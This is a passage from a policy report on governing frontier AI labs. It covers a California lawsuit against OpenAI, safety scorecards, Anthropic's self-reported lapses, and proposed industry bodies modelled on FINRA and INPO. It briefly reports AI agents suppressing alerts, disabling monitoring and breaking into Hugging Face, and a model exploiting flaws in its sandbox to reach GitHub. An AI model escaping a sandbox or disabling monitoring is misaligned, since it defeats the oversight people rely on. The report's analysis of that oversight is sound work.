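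The possible fine depends on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of the 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the total would be $265,000. If it instead counted a million customers who had each seen a misleading statement, the total would be $5 billion. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

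Court orders could matter more than the money. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. A judge or a settlement could require independent monitoring of tests, or give a named safety officer the power to stop them. Executives who ignored those terms could face penalties for contempt. That would go further than anything in SB 53. But a judge is not an expert on frontier models, and an order that fits the tests of 2026 might make little sense by the time the case ends.

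The suit could also make labs more secretive. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A lab's lawyers may decide it is safer to publish less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of hiding incidents, so staying silent is also risky. Labs would have a clearer reason to be open if the law required them to report serious near misses and counted prompt, honest reports in their favour.

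Private plaintiffs have also sued. Duball describes a class action over the same attack, filed in San Francisco by a nonprofit and a law firm, which alleges that OpenAI violated California's law against computer hacking. The plaintiffs argue that the company is responsible even if its agents acted on their own. If courts agree, a lab would have to pay for harm its models cause during tests even when no regulator had written a rule covering those tests. That would give executives a financial reason to listen to a safety lead who wants a test stopped, but it would not help victims of a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

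### The rules compared

| | Must the lab publish its framework? | Must it follow it? | Must an outsider check? | What is the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Yes, with redactions | Yes | No, but it must disclose whether outside evaluators took part | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, with redactions | Yes | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
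| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | Yes, a compliance audit every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (fines since August 2026) | A summary, where necessary; the AI Office gets the full text | Yes, for signatories; others must show they comply with the act in another way | Often for models, but only "as appropriate" for governance | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and possible removal from the market |
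| White House accord (first deadlines in December 2026) | No, but it must announce a roadmap for its controls | No rule on this | Yes, but with no date for finishing | None |
| California's Unfair Competition Law (the basis of the OpenAI suit) | No | No, but it must not mislead people about its practices | No, though a court can compel evidence | $2,500 per violation, repayment and court orders |

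## How well has self-governance worked?

Before California's law took effect in January 2026, no American law required frontier labs to follow a safety framework. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, so labs spent more than two years under rules that they wrote, interpreted and enforced themselves. The results are mixed. The leading labs have sometimes stopped work even when doing so hurt them, but they have also loosened promises that became inconvenient, and outsiders can't see enough of what they do to assess it well.

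### What labs can do that governments can't

A lab's staff can notice a danger before anyone outside knows the model exists. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions about where to post an experiment's results. One instruction was to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code, but the model was working in a test environment that blocked most of the internet. It spent an hour finding flaws in the environment, then used them to reach GitHub. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and developed safeguards against this kind of behaviour. A regulator could have done the same only if it had known about the model, read its logs and understood them.

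A lab that is first to see a danger may still fail to contain it. Kahn's article came out in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Labs can also change their rules faster than legislatures can. Illinois's governor signed the state's audit requirement in July 2026, but it doesn't begin until 2028. If a major model comes out every 110 days or so, about five will appear before then. By early September 2026, OpenAI had already added two safeguards for Astra, according to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). One monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and the other required an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company.

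Some of these decisions have been expensive. OpenAI paused training in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. No regulator is known to have ordered these steps. The labs chose when to stop and can resume when they like, but a company that cared only about revenue would probably not have stopped.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, published in October 2026, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can work under certain conditions. He thinks nobody will trust the six companies that signed the White House accord if they alone define safety and judge whether they have achieved it. He expects they would measure only how well AI can develop itself, how much it could help with cyber, biological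 or chemical attacks, and how controllable it is. He wants a national laboratory to help decide what to measure, and civil society groups to be able to add harms such as threats to children and privacy. Under his proposal, the industry would lead while outsiders watched, rather than each lab governing itself.

### Why some lab leaders want binding rules

Competition can push a lab to do things that its own leaders would not choose for the whole industry. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He stressed that this did not mean he thought greatly accelerating such research was the right collective choice. If every lab reasons this way, they can all end up moving faster than any of them wants.

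Pachocki promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but he does not think this will be enough. He wants to turn documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until such rules exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

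Three days later, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that frontier labs "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and asked Congress for mandatory ones. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had declined to support. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had warned in July that progress was outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology.

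Lab leaders can have selfish reasons to ask for regulation, because rules that apply to everyone also slow rivals, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But having those motives doesn't make their description of the problem wrong. Pachocki knows what competition makes OpenAI do, and he had little to gain by admitting it.

Another objection is that a lab can rewrite a rule when following it becomes a burden. A promise to pause is easy to make while dangerous models are years away, so it is only tested when they arrive. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before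 governments had built a durable replacement.

A lab also judges whether it has kept its own rules, as OpenAI did when it decided what its promise to "halt" development meant for Astra.

### How researchers have scored the labs

The most thorough check of voluntary promises covers an earlier set, the eight commitments that the Biden White House secured from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. The researchers gave credit only for what a company had published itself by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every indicator separately and agreed about 76 percent of the time, and the whole group settled the rest.

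The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

OpenAI had the best total but failed the indicator that comes closest to measuring a safety lead's power. This indicator covered a commitment to empower trust and safety teams, which mostly deal with the misuse of products and aren't the same as a preparedness function. A company got credit if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, qualified. Google did so partly because safety assessments were a step in its process for launching models.

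Companies did even worse on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. The average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, since describing a defence can help an attacker. In contrast, the average for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92 percent, largely because companies that made neither got full marks automatically.

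The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything. For example, all 16 companies had published what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making each commitment, what they did to meet it and what they changed because of it.

Other researchers have graded the safety frameworks themselves. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F, but gave only sample grades to illustrate the method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent.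 The median was 18 percent.

These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a research organisation, and one of them was the lead author of the risk management framework that supplied the criteria. They acknowledge that a young field would score poorly against industries with decades of practice. Comparing the labs with each other is therefore more useful than looking at the absolute scores. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

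The gap between typical and best practice was largest in governance, where the median score was 20 percent and a company that adopted its peers' best practices would score 75 percent. Most companies scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, while Anthropic scored 75 percent. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. These low scores are harder to excuse than weak tests for dangerous abilities, because better tests may require new science, while a lab can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor whenever it wants.

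The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weigh as they saw fit. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek failed.

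No company got more than a C− for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of much more powerful AI. The panel included well-known critics of the labs, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a different panel might have been more generous. But the institute's advice on governance is specific enough to judge on its merits. It recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

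### What a score leaves out

All these scorecards depend mainly on what companies publish or tell the researchers. Suppose one lab does 24 of the 30 things on a checklist but publishes evidence of only 12, while another does 15 and publishes evidence of them all. The first lab scores 40 percent and the second scores 50, even though the first does far more of the things on the list. The institute's survey reduces this problem, but only for companies that answer it fully.

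A score can also be too high, because a framework gets points for a promise whether or not the lab keeps it. Birch, the weaker of the two hypothetical labs, would get the same score for its framework as Alder, because they published the same text.

The July break-in shows that a lab can score well for its tests and still run one of them dangerously. The institute's July index ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, for its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month had escaped from one of OpenAI's tests. One incident does not prove the ranking wrong, since other labs may have had incidents that they didn't notice or disclose.

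The scorecards are still useful because they make it easy to see when a lab drops a promise, and they give labs that want a better grade a reason to publish more.

### Four lapses that Anthropic reported itself

Self-reporting can reveal lapses that no scorecard would find. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four ways it had fallen short. It had finished a set of evaluations three days late. It had also replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing whether a model could work on its own, but had not updated the policy. In one area, it had not designed its tests to leave the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

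The remaining lapse, probably the most important, was that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving them out can make a dangerous model look safe. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 10 percent of attempts, a single attempt will usually fail, but someone who makes ten has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

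Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It may well have been right, given what the models of 2024 could do, but it was judging the seriousness of its own mistakes. It responded to three of the four at least partly by changing or clarifying the policy. For the weak tests, it began to track the gaps systematically. One of its two general lessons was that its policies needed more flexibility.

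An outsider might instead have concluded that someone independent should check the tests before a release. But outsiders could hardly have discovered the missing techniques, and a lab that publishes its failures gives critics information that a more secretive competitor withholds. The weakness of self-reporting is that it depends on this openness, so it works best for the labs that need the least oversight.

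### A regulator that the industry pays for

An industry body could check all the labs against the same standards without waiting for Congress. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposes one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms, but those that sell securities to the public are generally required by law to join, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

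Under Hassabis's plan, labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. Industry would provide most of the testing body's funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so labs could not prepare their models for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs, which would directly address Pachocki's worry about competition.

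FINRA's record, as Kahn describes it, is a reason for some caution about self-governance. A former FINRA head of enforcement said its fines were too low, and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply properly. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms as "restricted", but did not label any in the first year. A consultancy that advises on lawsuits against brokers found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label.

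An AI body would be easier for its members to control. Nguyen attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of member firms and to a board with independent directors, which make it hard for a few companies to dominate. If three labs funded an AI body equally, one that quit would take away a third of the budget, compared with 0.03 percent in a body funded equally by 3,000 firms.

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three labs tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027 (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside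 auditors.

The labs had wanted federal oversight, but they decided to go ahead with the plan without it after a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. The most important part of FINRA is its power to enforce its standards, and Stan reported that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the labs' authority would have. A lab that failed a test might therefore face only embarrassment, or perhaps no consequence at all if the result stayed private.

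According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, the authority would also clarify how labs should carry out their existing safety promises. This could help safety leads if, for example, the authority required every lab to record why executives had overruled them. 李 also reports that the planners had not agreed on whether the authority should test models itself, and that they did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers at first. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors.

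The same report named Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers, although the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. Both are well qualified, but Barnes would be advising a body that certifies organisations like METR, and Christiano sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Because the field is so small, the authority would need strict rules on conflicts of interest from the start.

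In September, Musk suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Competitors have the expertise and motive to find faults, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate them, and few labs would want to show a rival their best unreleased model.

Someone has to make the lab act on test results, whoever does the testing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, argued in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves, and that labs should have to fix the problems that testing reveals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, similarly told Kahn that Hassabis's plan needed a clear route from voluntary to mandatory testing. Lehane agrees in principle, writing that industry standards should complement,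 not replace, mandatory federal rules.

### What gave the nuclear operators' institute its force

The American nuclear industry shows that an industry body can be demanding. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. They examine management and working habits as well as equipment, so their inspections are much closer to an audit of a preparedness function than to a test of a model.

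INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, but its members have strong reasons to listen. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, so a bad grade humiliates them in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can shut down a reactor, serves as a backstop.

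The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depends on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism became much more powerful once the plant was losing money every day. INPO sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left.

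The operators also depended on one another's safety, as Joseph Rees stressed in the title of his 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. Another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every plant in the country. Most operators were local monopolies at the time, so they lost nothing by helping a badly run plant improve. A serious accident at one AI lab could also bring strict rules for all of them, but its competitors might win its customers before then. AI labs therefore have less reason to help one another and more reason to hide what they know.

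| | FINRA | INPO | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | Firms that sell securities to the public, generally by law | Every US nuclear plant operator | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first; wider membership undecided |
| Which agency stands behind it? | The SEC | The NRC | None |
| What happens to a member that fails? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Pressure from peers, higher premiums and possible action by the NRC | Not yet set out |
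| What does the public see? | Penalties and brokers' records | Very little, because grades are confidential | Not yet set out |

Plants became much more reliable in the decades after INPO's founding, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Neither organization prevented a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

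INPO's secrecy would also be harder to defend in AI. Nuclear plant staff may speak more freely when their comments stay private, and the public can rely on the NRC to inspect the same plants. No American agency inspects frontier labs in this way, so if the AI authority kept its findings private, the public would have to trust the labs' own organisation.

The authority could gain some of INPO's force without a new law. Banks and hospitals could refuse to buy models from labs that didn't meet the authority's standards, and Nguyen wants such customers to help write those standards. An insurer could charge a lab more if the lab's safety lead had no power to delay a release. But no customer or insurer could order a lab to stop a dangerous test, as the NRC can order an operator to shut down a reactor.
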